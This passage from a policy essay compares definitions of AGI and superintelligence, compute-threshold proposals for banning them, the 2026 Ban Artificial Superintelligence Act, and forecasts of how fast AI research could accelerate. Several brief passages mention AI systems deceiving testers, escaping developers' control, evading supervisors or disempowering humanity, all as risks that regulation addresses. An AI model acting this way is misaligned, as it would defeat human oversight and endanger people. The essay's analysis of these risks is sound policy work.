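| Definition | Range of tasks | Comparison human | Autonomy | Copies and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Virtually all domains | Humans; existing groups for the collective form | Not specified | Can be enough to qualify |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Not specified | Not specified |
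| The institute's press release | Most cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Not specified | Not specified |
| ControlAI's introduction | Not specified | "Us" | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's book | Almost all prediction and steering | Any individual | Not specified | Not specified |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Whatever destroying humanity requires | Humanity combined | Implied | Not specified |
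| Aguirre's full AGI | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Top experts in every field | Required | Not specified |
| Aguirre's superintelligence | All domains | Humanity's collective expertise | Implied | Can count toward qualifying |

None of the definitions requires the system to do physical work itself, though a system that could destroy humanity would need some way to affect the physical world.

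### Banning a system before it exists

Building a system and then testing it is a poor way to enforce a ban on superintelligence, although it can show whether a company has met an ordinary research goal. If the campaigners are right about the danger, a superintelligent system might already be able to deceive its testers or escape by the time a test identified it. A developer also needs to know whether a training run is legal before starting it, when nobody can be sure what the finished system will be able to do.

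Lawmakers therefore need a *proxy*, something they can check in advance that usually goes along with the danger. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* explains that good proxies are hard to find because a technology's effects are still unclear early in its development, so lawmakers may choose the wrong one. Even a good proxy can go out of date, as the computer threshold in US export controls did.

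MIRI's draft agreement treats unauthorized AI development that breaks the agreement's limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. A government therefore would not have to prove what the developer was trying to build.

The most common proxy is the amount of compute a developer uses for training. Four proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

| Proposal | Threshold in training operations | What happens above it |
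|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Prohibition, with monitoring from 10²² |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ | Pause until a new department sets rules |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | 10²⁶ | Mandatory evaluation |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |

*AI 2027* estimates that training took about 3 × 10²³ operations for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure is above the first two thresholds and below the others. MIRI would allow a training run the size of GPT-3's under monitoring, but not one the size of GPT-4's. Aguirre's limit would allow a run 50 times as large as GPT-4's.

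Compute is easier to measure than intelligence, but better algorithms reduce how much of it a given level of ability requires. If they halved the requirement every year, a system that needed 10²⁶ operations at first would need only about 6 × 10²⁴ after four years, which is below the threshold in the 2026 bill. According to Congress Docket, the 2025 bill would let the secretary of energy propose a different definition of an advanced AI system, subject to approval by Congress. This is more flexible than a fixed number, but Congress would have to act faster than developers improve their algorithms.

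Another approach is to restrict research. MIRI's draft agreement would limit work on more efficient algorithms, partly so that its compute threshold remains useful. *A Narrow Path* would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can break out of the environment they run in. These rules more directly target how superintelligence might arise, but inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can detect new ideas. A strict rule against AI improving AI could also apply to OpenAI's automated research intern, which is still far from superintelligence.

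### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vermont) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. The bill combines a definition of superintelligence with both kinds of proxy. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison, according to Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

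The definition became more demanding during the month. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" people at a "broad range" of cognitive tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. If the comparison is with the average person, this is close to the human-competitive level in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which gives OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 as examples. Both came out in 2024, so the summary's definition of superintelligence could have included systems that were already two years old.

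*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the bill introduced on September 23, a superintelligence must exceed human performance in *most* domains or tasks. The bill still doesn't make clear which humans. A system that did better than typical people at 51% of tasks would arguably qualify, though Aguirre would not call it even expert-competitive. If the comparison is with the best person at each task, the definition is about as strict as the one in the institute's press release.

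A system also qualifies if it can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. This test resembles the one in MIRI's draft agreement but is easier to meet, because humanity could lose control of its future without dying out. The early summary gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as examples of disempowerment. If the courts read the word that broadly, a system that was very good at hacking and propaganda might qualify even if it was bad at science.

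The definition in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, is harder to meet in one respect, because it combines several conditions. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* describes systems that can work alone for long periods, match or exceed people in most areas of thinking, and perhaps modify themselves to get around human control. A highly capable system that needed frequent instructions would not meet that description, though it could still be superintelligent under the 2026 bill.

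### Precursor traits and present systems

The 2026 bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six such traits and that a system with any of them would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. They include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

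Reason argues that this would ban systems that companies already use. The sponsors' press release said that present models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. Reason also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, mostly because of AI's help with research. Whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it is debatable, but Reason notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

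To "automate" AI research could, more narrowly, mean to do the whole job, including choosing what to study, and OpenAI's staff still set its research priorities. This reading is harder to defend because the sponsors evidently think present models can automate research in the sense they care about. The trait of deceiving humans is even broader. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie or bluff in a card game, so unless the full text limits this trait, it could apply to systems much weaker than the leading models.

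Casar has not answered this criticism directly. When he and Sanders introduced the bill, two months before Reason's article, he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Stan also describes a limited pause, covering only systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. But the ban on precursor traits is separate from the pause, and Reason describes it without a size threshold, so a small model that could hack into computers would be exempt from the pause but still illegal.

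The sponsors might accept that some present systems would be illegal. Their September 3 announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, justified the bill by describing AI agents that had already escaped their developers' control. It also listed supervising the "removal of dangerous capabilities" and the "destruction of artificial superintelligence" as separate duties of the new department. This suggests that companies could make some existing models legal by removing the banned traits. That policy is coherent, but it makes the bill much broader than its title.

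The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed a permanent ban imposed by the US alone, though he accepted that a pause of several years might be necessary and supported a new AI agency. He was responding to the September 3 announcement, before the sponsors raised the standard from matching people to exceeding them. His objection still applies because the ban is still permanent.

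By November, Casar was also calling for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thought some Republicans might support. Such a bill would need to define recursive self-improvement instead of superintelligence. Reason found that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. On December 1, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quoted Casar calling for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control". This phrase makes the ban's purpose clear, but a developer would still need to know in advance which systems people could control.

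### A million copies of a top expert

Suppose a company has an AI system exactly as good as the world's best molecular biologist and runs a million copies of it, each at 100 times human speed. Together they can do as much thinking as 100 million such biologists, though no copy is smarter than the original.

The group of copies is probably not a superintelligence at first, because the copies know only biology. They could not write a better contract than a good lawyer. But if they can learn as people do, ten years of legal study would take each copy about five weeks. Some copies could study law while others studied engineering or economics, and within months the group might have expertise in most fields. Skills that require physical practice or experience with real clients would take longer.

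Now suppose each copy starts out equal to the best expert in every field, which makes it a full AGI by Aguirre's definition. The group fits Bostrom's collective form, since 100 million top experts who cooperated well would vastly outperform any existing organization on work they could divide up. It arguably fits the speed form too (although Bostrom's examples run much faster), but it does not fit the quality form.

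The *Statement on Superintelligence* gives a less certain result. If both have unlimited time, one copy of the AI only equals the best person, but it easily outperforms that person if there is a deadline. All the copies together have a further advantage on tasks whose answers are easy to check. A million copies could try a million approaches to a proof and keep one that worked. They would gain less on a novel, because they might not be able to tell which of a million drafts was best.

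Under MIRI's draft agreement, the copies count as superintelligence if they could destroy humanity. A hundred million experts in weapons, hacking and persuasion could plausibly do so, especially if people had already given them control of factories and laboratories. The bill's definition probably also covers them, since each copy is better than nearly everyone at nearly every task. A defendant might argue that equaling the best person does not "exceed" human performance, but that would work only if the law compared AI with the best person in each field.

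Aguirre's account leaves it unclear whether powerful AI counts as superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* describes a "bare baseline" for superintelligence as many AGIs running at 100 times human speed, each "much more capable than even the top human expert". The million copies fall short of this baseline because each only equals the top expert. But Aguirre's shorter definition allows a system to outperform collective human expertise through speed alone, which the copies could probably do on most work. A footnote to the baseline also mentions Amodei's country of geniuses, so Aguirre apparently considers powerful AI at least similar to the lowest form of superintelligence.

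The most reasonable conclusion is that the million all-round experts are a superintelligence and the million biologists are not one yet. A definition that excluded the all-round experts because no single copy was smarter than a person would leave out a group that could outthink every government and company in the world. A developer could also avoid the ban by training one legal model and buying enough chips to run a million copies, which is also a way around limits on training compute.

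Aguirre deals with this by also limiting how fast a system can compute while it is running, to 10²⁰ operations per second. If one copy at human speed needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a million copies at 100 times that speed need 10²³. That is 1,000 times the limit, so only 1,000 of the fast copies could run. These numbers are only illustrative, because the first powerful systems might need far more or far less computing per copy.

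The company could claim that it was running a million separate systems, each well under the limit. *Compute accounting technical details*, an appendix to Keep the Future Human, offers a way to answer this by counting all the computation that could have changed a given output, including computation used to produce the system's input. So if one copy uses another's findings, the other copy's work counts too. Copies that never exchange information would count separately, but they would also be much less able to act as a group.

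### Superintelligence on the research scale

The definitions that cover essentially all cognitive tasks probably belong at supremacy, because those tasks include AI research, which the definitions that cover only most tasks could leave out. The positions below assume that a company can afford enough copies of the AI to replace its staff, though none of the definitions guarantees this.

| Definition | Likely position |
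|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence*; MIRI's book; Aguirre's superintelligence | Supremacy |
| The institute's press release | Supremacy if the tasks include AI research |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Parity or supremacy |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Probably supremacy, but possibly much lower |
| The 2026 bill, compared with typical people at most tasks | Below adequacy or at adequacy |
| The 2026 bill, compared with the best people at most tasks | Supremacy if the tasks include AI research |

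A million fast copies of the best all-round expert would also be at supremacy, because waiting for a human researcher's advice would take each copy far more time than the advice was worth. The million biologists would not start at supremacy, because they would first have to learn AI research. Their place on the scale would depend on how much research taste they could acquire from reading papers and running experiments.

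The definition in MIRI's draft agreement is hard to place on the scale because destroying humanity and doing AI research require different skills. A system that could outmaneuver every government would probably also be an excellent researcher, but one that specialized in designing viruses might be no use at choosing machine learning experiments. The bill's test for disempowering humanity is hard to place for the same reason.

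The first precursor trait in the bill covers AI that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research, but these two abilities belong at different positions on the scale. AI that could automate the whole research process would be at adequacy or higher. AI that greatly accelerated research could still be below adequacy if it achieved nothing without the human staff. The bill could therefore outlaw a system at the lowest position on the scale because it might lead to one at the highest.

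## Which milestones rank above which

The table lists the milestones roughly in order of their likely position on the research scale. The positions assume that a company can afford to run many copies of the system.

| Milestone | Research scale | Tasks | Comparison human | Autonomy | Copies, speed and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Below adequacy | Well-defined research tasks, some taking a few days | Skilled researcher, for task length only | Works under human direction | Not specified |
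| Automated Coder (December 2025) | Probably adequacy | Coding in AI research | The company's human coders | Full for coding | 5% of company compute |
| Competent AGI | Adequacy | Most cognitive tasks | Median skilled adult | Not required | Not specified |
| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Adequacy or higher | Larger AI research projects | Not specified | High, with human supervision | Not specified |
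| The charter's AGI | Anywhere, depending on the reading | Most economically valuable work, perhaps including physical work | Typical workers or top experts | High | Not specified, but low cost may count |
| Superintelligence in the 2026 bill | Anywhere, depending on the reading | Most domains or tasks | Unclear | Not specified | Not specified |
| Superhuman coder (April 2025) | Narrowly parity | Coding in AI research | The company's top coder | People choose the experiments | 30 times the speed and number, on 5% of compute |
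| Exceptional AGI | Parity | Most cognitive tasks | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Not required | Not specified |
| Powerful AI | Adequacy to supremacy, most likely parity | Most relevant fields, or every remote task | Nobel laureates, or the best person at each task | Works alone for up to weeks | Millions of fast copies (2024 version only) |
| Superhuman AI researcher (December 2025) | Parity or supremacy | All of AI research | A staff of top researchers | Full | 5% of compute for coding, 1% for research taste |
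| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Parity or supremacy | Virtually all cognitive tasks, or 95% of remote jobs | Top experts | Full | Any 10% of remote jobs on half of US AI compute |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Parity or supremacy | Roughly all intellectual tasks | Top experts in every field | Full | Not specified |
| Superhuman AI researcher (April 2025) | Supremacy | All of AI research | The best researcher | Full | 30 times the speed and number |
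| Superintelligent AI researcher | Supremacy | All of AI research | Far above the best researcher | Full | As for the superhuman AI researcher |
| Superhuman general AI (Level 5) | Supremacy | Most cognitive tasks | Everyone | Not required | Not specified |
| *AI 2027*'s superintelligence | Supremacy | Every cognitive task, or 95% of remote jobs | Far above the best professional | Full | Roughly as for the superhuman AI researcher (April version) |
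| Superintelligence in the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Supremacy | Essentially all cognitive tasks | "All humans" | Not specified | Not specified |

The order of the rows is only a partial ranking. As Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human, an AI system can be far above people in some abilities and far below in others, so a system that meets a milestone near the bottom of the table can fail one near the top. We have to compare the milestones in pairs to find out which rankings are reliable.

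### Coders and researchers

The superhuman coder ranks above OpenAI's research intern almost by definition. A system that implements experiments 30 times as fast as a company's top coder can surely implement one that would take a skilled researcher three days. The ranking would be wrong only if an intern also had to be good at other research tasks, such as analyzing results or writing them up. The taxonomy OpenAI uses counts these as research, but OpenAI's definition of an intern doesn't require every kind. An intern clearly doesn't have to be a superhuman coder, because it can be slow, expensive and in need of frequent help.

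Both versions of *AI 2027*'s superhuman AI researcher rank above OpenAI's automated AI researcher in research ability. A system that can do all AI research as well as the best researcher can deliver a larger project on its own, as OpenAI's milestone requires. This is true even if OpenAI's system has to set its own research questions, as Kahn wrote, because choosing questions is part of research. A system with the skill of an ordinary professional could also deliver the project, but it would fall well short of both versions of *AI 2027*'s milestone.

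Unlike *AI 2027*'s milestone, OpenAI's goal also requires that the system advance alignment as well as deep learning, and that it be able to work under human supervision. Kokotajlo and Lifland are concerned with how quickly AI systems can make AI more capable. A system that was brilliant at this but did careless alignment research, or evaded its supervisors, would be a superhuman AI researcher but not what OpenAI says it wants to build. The ranking is therefore true by definition for research ability, but is only an expectation for OpenAI's goal as a whole.

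The definitions of OpenAI's automated researcher and the superhuman coder don't establish which ranks higher, because the coder doesn't have to choose experiments and the automated researcher doesn't have to be fast or cheap. Greenblatt's 2026 Redwood Research post contains evidence for either one coming first. He finds that AI systems have poor taste and judgment in many areas, and that these are improving much more slowly than their general ability to work as agents. This suggests the coder will come before the automated researcher, and it is also the best reason to expect the coder before the superhuman AI researcher.

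However, Greenblatt recognizes that much current progress comes from fairly uninteresting research that doesn't depend on clever ideas. With moderately better taste, AI systems might do months of work on large parts of a project while people supplied the ideas. OpenAI could plausibly call such a system an automated researcher, even if it was far less than 30 times as fast as the company's top coder. Which milestone comes first may depend mostly on how much of a project OpenAI expects its system to handle alone.

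### The charter's AGI

The definitions of the charter's AGI and the superhuman AI researcher don't determine which ranks higher either. A system could do all of AI research but no other job, or do most office work without any research taste.

Whether AGI is likely to arrive before or after the superhuman AI researcher depends on how demanding the definition of AGI is. AGI will probably arrive first if it only has to do just over half of remote tasks more cheaply than typical workers, but it will probably arrive later if it has to outperform top experts or do most physical work.

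The hardest milestone to rank is an AGI that outperforms typical workers in nearly all remote jobs. It requires less skill than matching the best AI researcher, but across hundreds of occupations. In the timeline that Greenblatt worked out for Anthropic's prediction, published by Redwood Research, performance in other fields lags somewhat behind AI research, then catches up quickly because automated research reduces the data that AI systems need to learn a new field. That would put matching the best AI researcher first. But matching that researcher's taste is a much higher standard than outperforming typical accountants and project managers, so the AGI could plausibly come first instead.

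The charter's AGI probably ranks above Google DeepMind's Competent level, though the definitions don't guarantee it. An AI system could equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, but need a person to assign each one and cost twice a worker's salary. It would be a Competent AGI but not a "highly autonomous" system that outperforms people. A system could also outperform people at most paid work without reaching the Competent level, because it could be bad at the many cognitive tasks people do for free, such as settling a family argument or learning a new card game. This is less likely, since most jobs require some of the same social and learning skills.

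This pair is easy to confuse because both levels go by the name AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for the Competent level. Morris and colleagues had matched the AGI of OpenAI's charter to Exceptional, two levels higher. Shane Legg is an author of both papers. If Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced AGI, they could be describing very different systems.

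### Powerful AI

Powerful AI ranks above the charter's AGI by definition if "work" in the charter means remote work and powerful AI exceeds the most capable people at every remote task, as the stricter part of Amodei's definition requires. Such a system would outperform people at most remote work on any reading of "most".

The ranking is less certain if either condition fails. If powerful AI only has to outdo Nobel laureates in most relevant fields, it will probably outperform office workers too, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. If the charter includes physical jobs, powerful AI would probably qualify only if the charter counts tasks rather than whole jobs, because it has no body.

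Powerful AI also ranks above OpenAI's automated AI researcher. On the strict reading this is true by definition, because delivering a research project is remote work. On the looser reading it is strongly expected, because the fields Amodei names include programming, math and engineering. The main doubt is that Amodei describes tasks of up to several weeks, while a larger research project could take months. Given this ranking, Anthropic gave an earlier date for the more demanding milestone, although its date was a forecast and OpenAI's is a goal.

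The strict version of powerful AI ranks above Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), or very close to it. It exceeds the best person at every remote task, which is more skill than TED-AI requires. If the US has 40 million remote jobs, a TED-AI must also be able to do any 3.8 million of them at once on half of the country's AI compute. Powerful AI should meet this requirement too, because it must be able to run as millions of copies on the resources that trained it. With two million copies, each would have to do the work of only about two people, and each would work at ten or more times human speed.

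TED-AI does not rank above powerful AI, because TED-AI only has to equal top experts and can work at ordinary human speed. On the looser reading of Amodei's definition, powerful AI does not rank above TED-AI either, because a system that outdid Nobel laureates in most sciences but couldn't negotiate a contract or edit a video might fail to automate 95% of remote jobs.

Greenblatt's test for powerful AI puts it even closer to TED-AI. The test requires the ability to do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to do perhaps more than 25% of that work in the US. TED-AI requires the ability to do 95% of those jobs, with enough copies to do 10% of the work. The two milestones are nearly the same, so a forecast for one is useful evidence about the other, which is unusual among the milestones in the table.

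### Powerful AI and superintelligence

Superintelligence, as the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes it, would need more skill than powerful AI because it has to "significantly" outperform all humans. But the Statement doesn't require a particular speed or number of copies, so superintelligence is expected to rank above powerful AI but isn't guaranteed to.

The expectation is reasonable for a single copy of powerful AI, but a country of geniuses might already be a superintelligence. Under an unusually concrete test from Genewein and colleagues, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in at most a tenth of the time.

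Suppose 30,000 experts work for ten years, which is 300,000 expert-years. Two million copies of powerful AI, each working at ten times human speed, would do 20 million expert-years of work in one year, about 67 times as much. The copies would easily pass the test on problems that can be divided into parts, such as checking a vast number of possible proofs. They might fail on problems that depend on a single deep idea or a slow physical experiment. Genewein and colleagues require success at virtually all tasks, so powerful AI would be a borderline case of superintelligence by this test.

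If courts compare AI with typical people when they apply the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Act's "superintelligence" would rank below powerful AI instead of above it, because a system far weaker than powerful AI would count as a superintelligence.

### Three imagined systems

Real AI systems may not develop in the expected order. Three imagined ones show which rankings could fail:

- The *specialist* is better than every AI researcher, and fast and cheap enough to meet *AI 2027*'s requirements. It can't do a lawyer's job, or most others.
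- The *average worker* equals the median worker in every job, including plumbing and surgery, at a tenth of the wage.
- The *slow genius* produces much better work than anyone alive at every cognitive task. There is only one copy, it takes twice as long as a person, and it costs 100 times as much.

| Milestone | Specialist | Average worker | Slow genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | Yes | Yes | Yes |
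| OpenAI's automated AI researcher | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Superhuman coder | Yes | No | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Yes | No | No |
| Competent AGI | No | Yes | Yes |
| The charter's AGI | No | If being cheaper counts | If only quality counts |
| Powerful AI, 2024 definition | No | No | No |
| Powerful AI, 2025 submission | No | No | Yes |
| TED-AI, short version | No | No | Yes |
| TED-AI, precise version | No | Probably | No |
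| Superintelligence in the *Statement* | No | No | Yes |
| **Research scale** | Supremacy | Adequacy or parity | Adequacy |

The specialist is at supremacy in AI research but isn't a Competent AGI, although that milestone probably belongs two positions lower. It would contradict the expectation that the weakest kinds of AGI come before the superhuman AI researcher. The 2026 bill wouldn't count it as a superintelligence, but would probably ban it anyway because it could automate AI research.

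In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to master AI research before it can run chip factories and power plants, because automated research would probably produce systems that need far less data to learn physical skills. The average worker reverses that order, since it could run the factories while excellent human researchers were still supplying most of the good ideas. Although it ranks below the specialist on the research scale, it would probably change the economy far more at first. It also shows why powerful AI doesn't always rank above the charter's AGI. If the charter counts whole jobs and includes physical ones, the average worker could qualify while a country of geniuses without bodies did not.

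The slow genius is the hardest system to place in the table. It meets the Statement's definition of superintelligence, which the table places at supremacy, yet a company that replaced its researchers with this one system would see its progress nearly stop. It isn't even an Automated Coder, because one slow copy can't do as much coding as a whole staff. Definitions that set no limit on speed or cost can't distinguish it from a system that would transform the world.

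A system like this might not stay expensive for long. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year. At that rate, the slow genius would cost the same as a person after a little over three years. They add that the most advanced systems may need much more compute than today's, so the first version could cost far more than in this example.

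The rankings that are true by definition hold for all three systems. For instance, the only one that is a superhuman AI researcher is also a superhuman coder. The only rankings that fail are those based on expectation, which depend on what companies choose to train AI to do and how quickly costs fall.

### How others rank the milestones

The AI Futures Project treats AGI as roughly equivalent to TED-AI, so AGI is expected to rank above the superhuman AI researcher. The project's model of AI progress places TED-AI after full automation of AI research. But the project calls the model's translation from research ability to general ability "very rough", so the model is only weak evidence for that order.

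The group isn't fully consistent about AGI, either. It has mostly replaced the term with more precise milestones, but sometimes uses it for all of them together. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* includes a graph of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI since 2018, though some of the earlier forecasts were for other milestones. Kokotajlo's figure from November 2020 was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for the automation of 99% of fully remote jobs. Lifland's figure for 2021 was for transformative AI. The graph shows how far off advanced AI seemed to them, but any change in their forecasts could be partly due to the change of milestone.

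Other groups place AGI lower. METR uses the term for AI that can take over nearly all cognitive work with an expert's skill, even on difficult projects lasting months. This is well above the median person but doesn't require the ability of a *top* expert. Genewein and colleagues set the level at the median person. They also suggest that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between their AGI and the much stronger system they usually call superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's AGI could therefore count as superintelligence in Google DeepMind's terms.

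Genewein and colleagues considered another definition of superintelligence, under which a system qualifies if adding a large group of people to it makes almost no difference to its performance. They thought this could be a much higher standard than outperforming large groups of experts, because people with the AI's help might keep getting better results than the AI alone. If they are right, a superintelligence could surpass every human research team and still benefit from human help. It would then have reached parity in AI research but not supremacy, though this is unlikely because waiting for slow human colleagues would delay the work.

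Sarma and colleagues rank TED-AI above "high-level machine intelligence", which they define as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. TED-AI does require more skill, since its standard is top experts rather than typical workers. But "most human professions" could include physical ones, while TED-AI covers only cognitive work. The average worker from the example would count as high-level machine intelligence, but a TED-AI without a body might not, so this ranking is also an expectation.

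According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks and superintelligence as going far beyond that. Superintelligence ranks above AGI by definition, because it requires more skill at the same tasks.

### If the milestones arrive together

One objection is that these rankings, such as whether powerful AI comes before TED-AI, won't matter in practice. Once AI can do AI research, it may improve so quickly that it passes every remaining milestone within months.

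This could be true of the highest milestones. If a superhuman AI researcher produced a superintelligence within weeks, nobody would have time to make separate plans for the stages in between. But it doesn't apply to milestones that AI can reach without automating research. OpenAI's research intern and the weaker readings of the charter's AGI could come long before AI progress speeds up that much. Someone who hears that a company has built AGI needs to know whether the company means one of these less capable systems or one that can replace its researchers.

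Even the later milestones may not arrive together. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, AI goes from automated research to superintelligence in months. In others, the acceleration dies down, and superintelligence arrives only once more compute is available.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues almost the opposite of the objection, that definitions matter more as the milestones get closer. For someone who expects a milestone within a few years, a change of definition "can easily double or triple" the median forecast. Two extra years barely change a forecast of 40 years, but they turn a forecast of one year into three.

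The order of the milestones also matters for deciding when to act. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher arrives in January, TED-AI in July and superintelligence in October. A government that planned to step in at "AGI", by which it meant TED-AI, would have three months before superintelligence. If it had chosen the superhuman AI researcher instead, it would have nine. The closer together the milestones are, the less time a government has to act if it chooses a late one.

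An expected order also makes forecasts easier to test early. To judge Anthropic's prediction before mid-2027, Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI to the milestones that should come before it. In his timeline, AI first does the job of a junior research engineer with some management, then automates research engineering, and then automates AI research as a whole. If the earlier milestones are late, powerful AI will probably be late too, unless a breakthrough lets AI pass several milestones at once.

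## How far apart the milestones are

Even when two milestones rank in a clear order, the gap between them could be weeks or decades. Published estimates of these gaps vary widely, mainly because forecasters disagree about how much AI systems will speed up the research needed to get from one milestone to the next.

### From 118 years of research to about one year

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimated how long people would need to get from each *AI 2027* milestone to the next without AI's help and with a fixed amount of computing power. They then divided these times by the progress multiplier, which they expected to keep rising as AI improved.

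| Gap | Human-only research | Progress multiplier | Forecast gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5, rising to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25, rising to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250, rising to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

Take the 19 years in the middle row. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the research would take about nine months. If it were 250 from the start, the research would take about four weeks. The forecast lies in between because the multiplier rises from 25 to 250 along the way. If it rises exponentially with the amount of research completed, the gap in years is:

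T = H × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

Here *H* is the human-only time, and *M₁* and *M₂* are the multipliers at the start and the end. The result is 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or 0.30 years, about three and a half months. The first half of the research takes 2.7 months and the second half takes less than one, because the AI is much faster by then.

The same formula gives 0.16 years for the last gap and 0.4 years for the first. The forecast for the first gap, which includes a 15% chance that the coder is already a superhuman AI researcher, is slightly shorter.

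The three forecast gaps add up to about nine months. The median forecast for the whole period is about a year, because the median of a sum need not equal the sum of the medians. The forecast is very uncertain. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the 80% range for superintelligence would run from June 2027 to after 2100.

Most of the compression depends on the multiplier continuing to rise. If it stopped rising at 25, the last 114 years of research would take about four and a half years. If it stopped at 5, all 118 years of research would take almost 24 years.

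### Where the numbers came from

The four-year estimate for the first gap combines several possibilities. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 25% chance that the coder would only need new training exercises, which people could build in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the exercises would need much more computing power, and another 30% chance that researchers would have to invent new methods. In either case, they expected people to need about five years.

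For the second gap, they assumed that each doubling of all the research done so far multiplies AI's research ability by the same factor. They guessed that AI would match a company's median researcher after 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after 15, which is 1.5 times as much. The step from the best researcher to a superintelligent one is twice as large as the step from median to best, so the total must grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19 years. If the step from median to best took 10 years instead of 5, the same method would add 60 years.

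Two estimates support the multiplier of 25. The first starts with every researcher working 30 times as fast. Because the chips would not speed up, research would go only about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers would multiply that by 3, and making them all as good as the best would multiply it by another 2.5. Copies of one system would share blind spots, which lowers the total to about 26. The second estimate, based on a survey of five current and former AI company employees, is 24. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both estimates use the same guess about the value of better researchers.

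Professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave longer gaps, 0.55 years for the first and one year for the second. They thought people could close the second gap in only 11.5 years, so they must have expected AI to speed up the research much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland did.

### Whether each doubling takes less time

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model replaced these calculations. With Lifland's settings, it gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance of doing so within three. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60%, partly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Companies with vast amounts of AI labor might also switch to research that needs less computing power.

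In the model, a fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the last. Better research taste speeds up the doublings, but they slow down as good ideas become harder to find. In the April 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the December model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the one before if research taste were the only thing improving.

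If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings would take 13 months at the April rate but almost nine years at the December rate. The December model forecasts faster progress than this because companies also add computing power and automate more of their coding. In 38% of its simulations, better taste alone made the doublings speed up.

Much of the dispute is about *r*, the number of times AI's research ability doubles when the total amount of research doubles. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. The April forecast used values between 1.56 and 2.77. Tom Davidson, whose work on takeoff speeds the forecast drew on, later put *r* at about 1.2. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued that it is probably near or below 1, because research also needs experiments and data. The December model doesn't use *r*, but its median case corresponds to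 a value of about 0.8 for taste alone, which moved the group close to its critics' position.

People usually estimate *r* by measuring how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old one. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses abilities that the old algorithm could never reach. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Davidson doubled his estimate to allow for these new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland considered that adjustment too small. Their point is sound and supports a higher *r*, but it doesn't show how much higher.

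In August 2026, the group updated the model to include the time needed to train each new system, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who co-wrote *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks would make the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI take at least six months.

### How the forecasts changed in 2026

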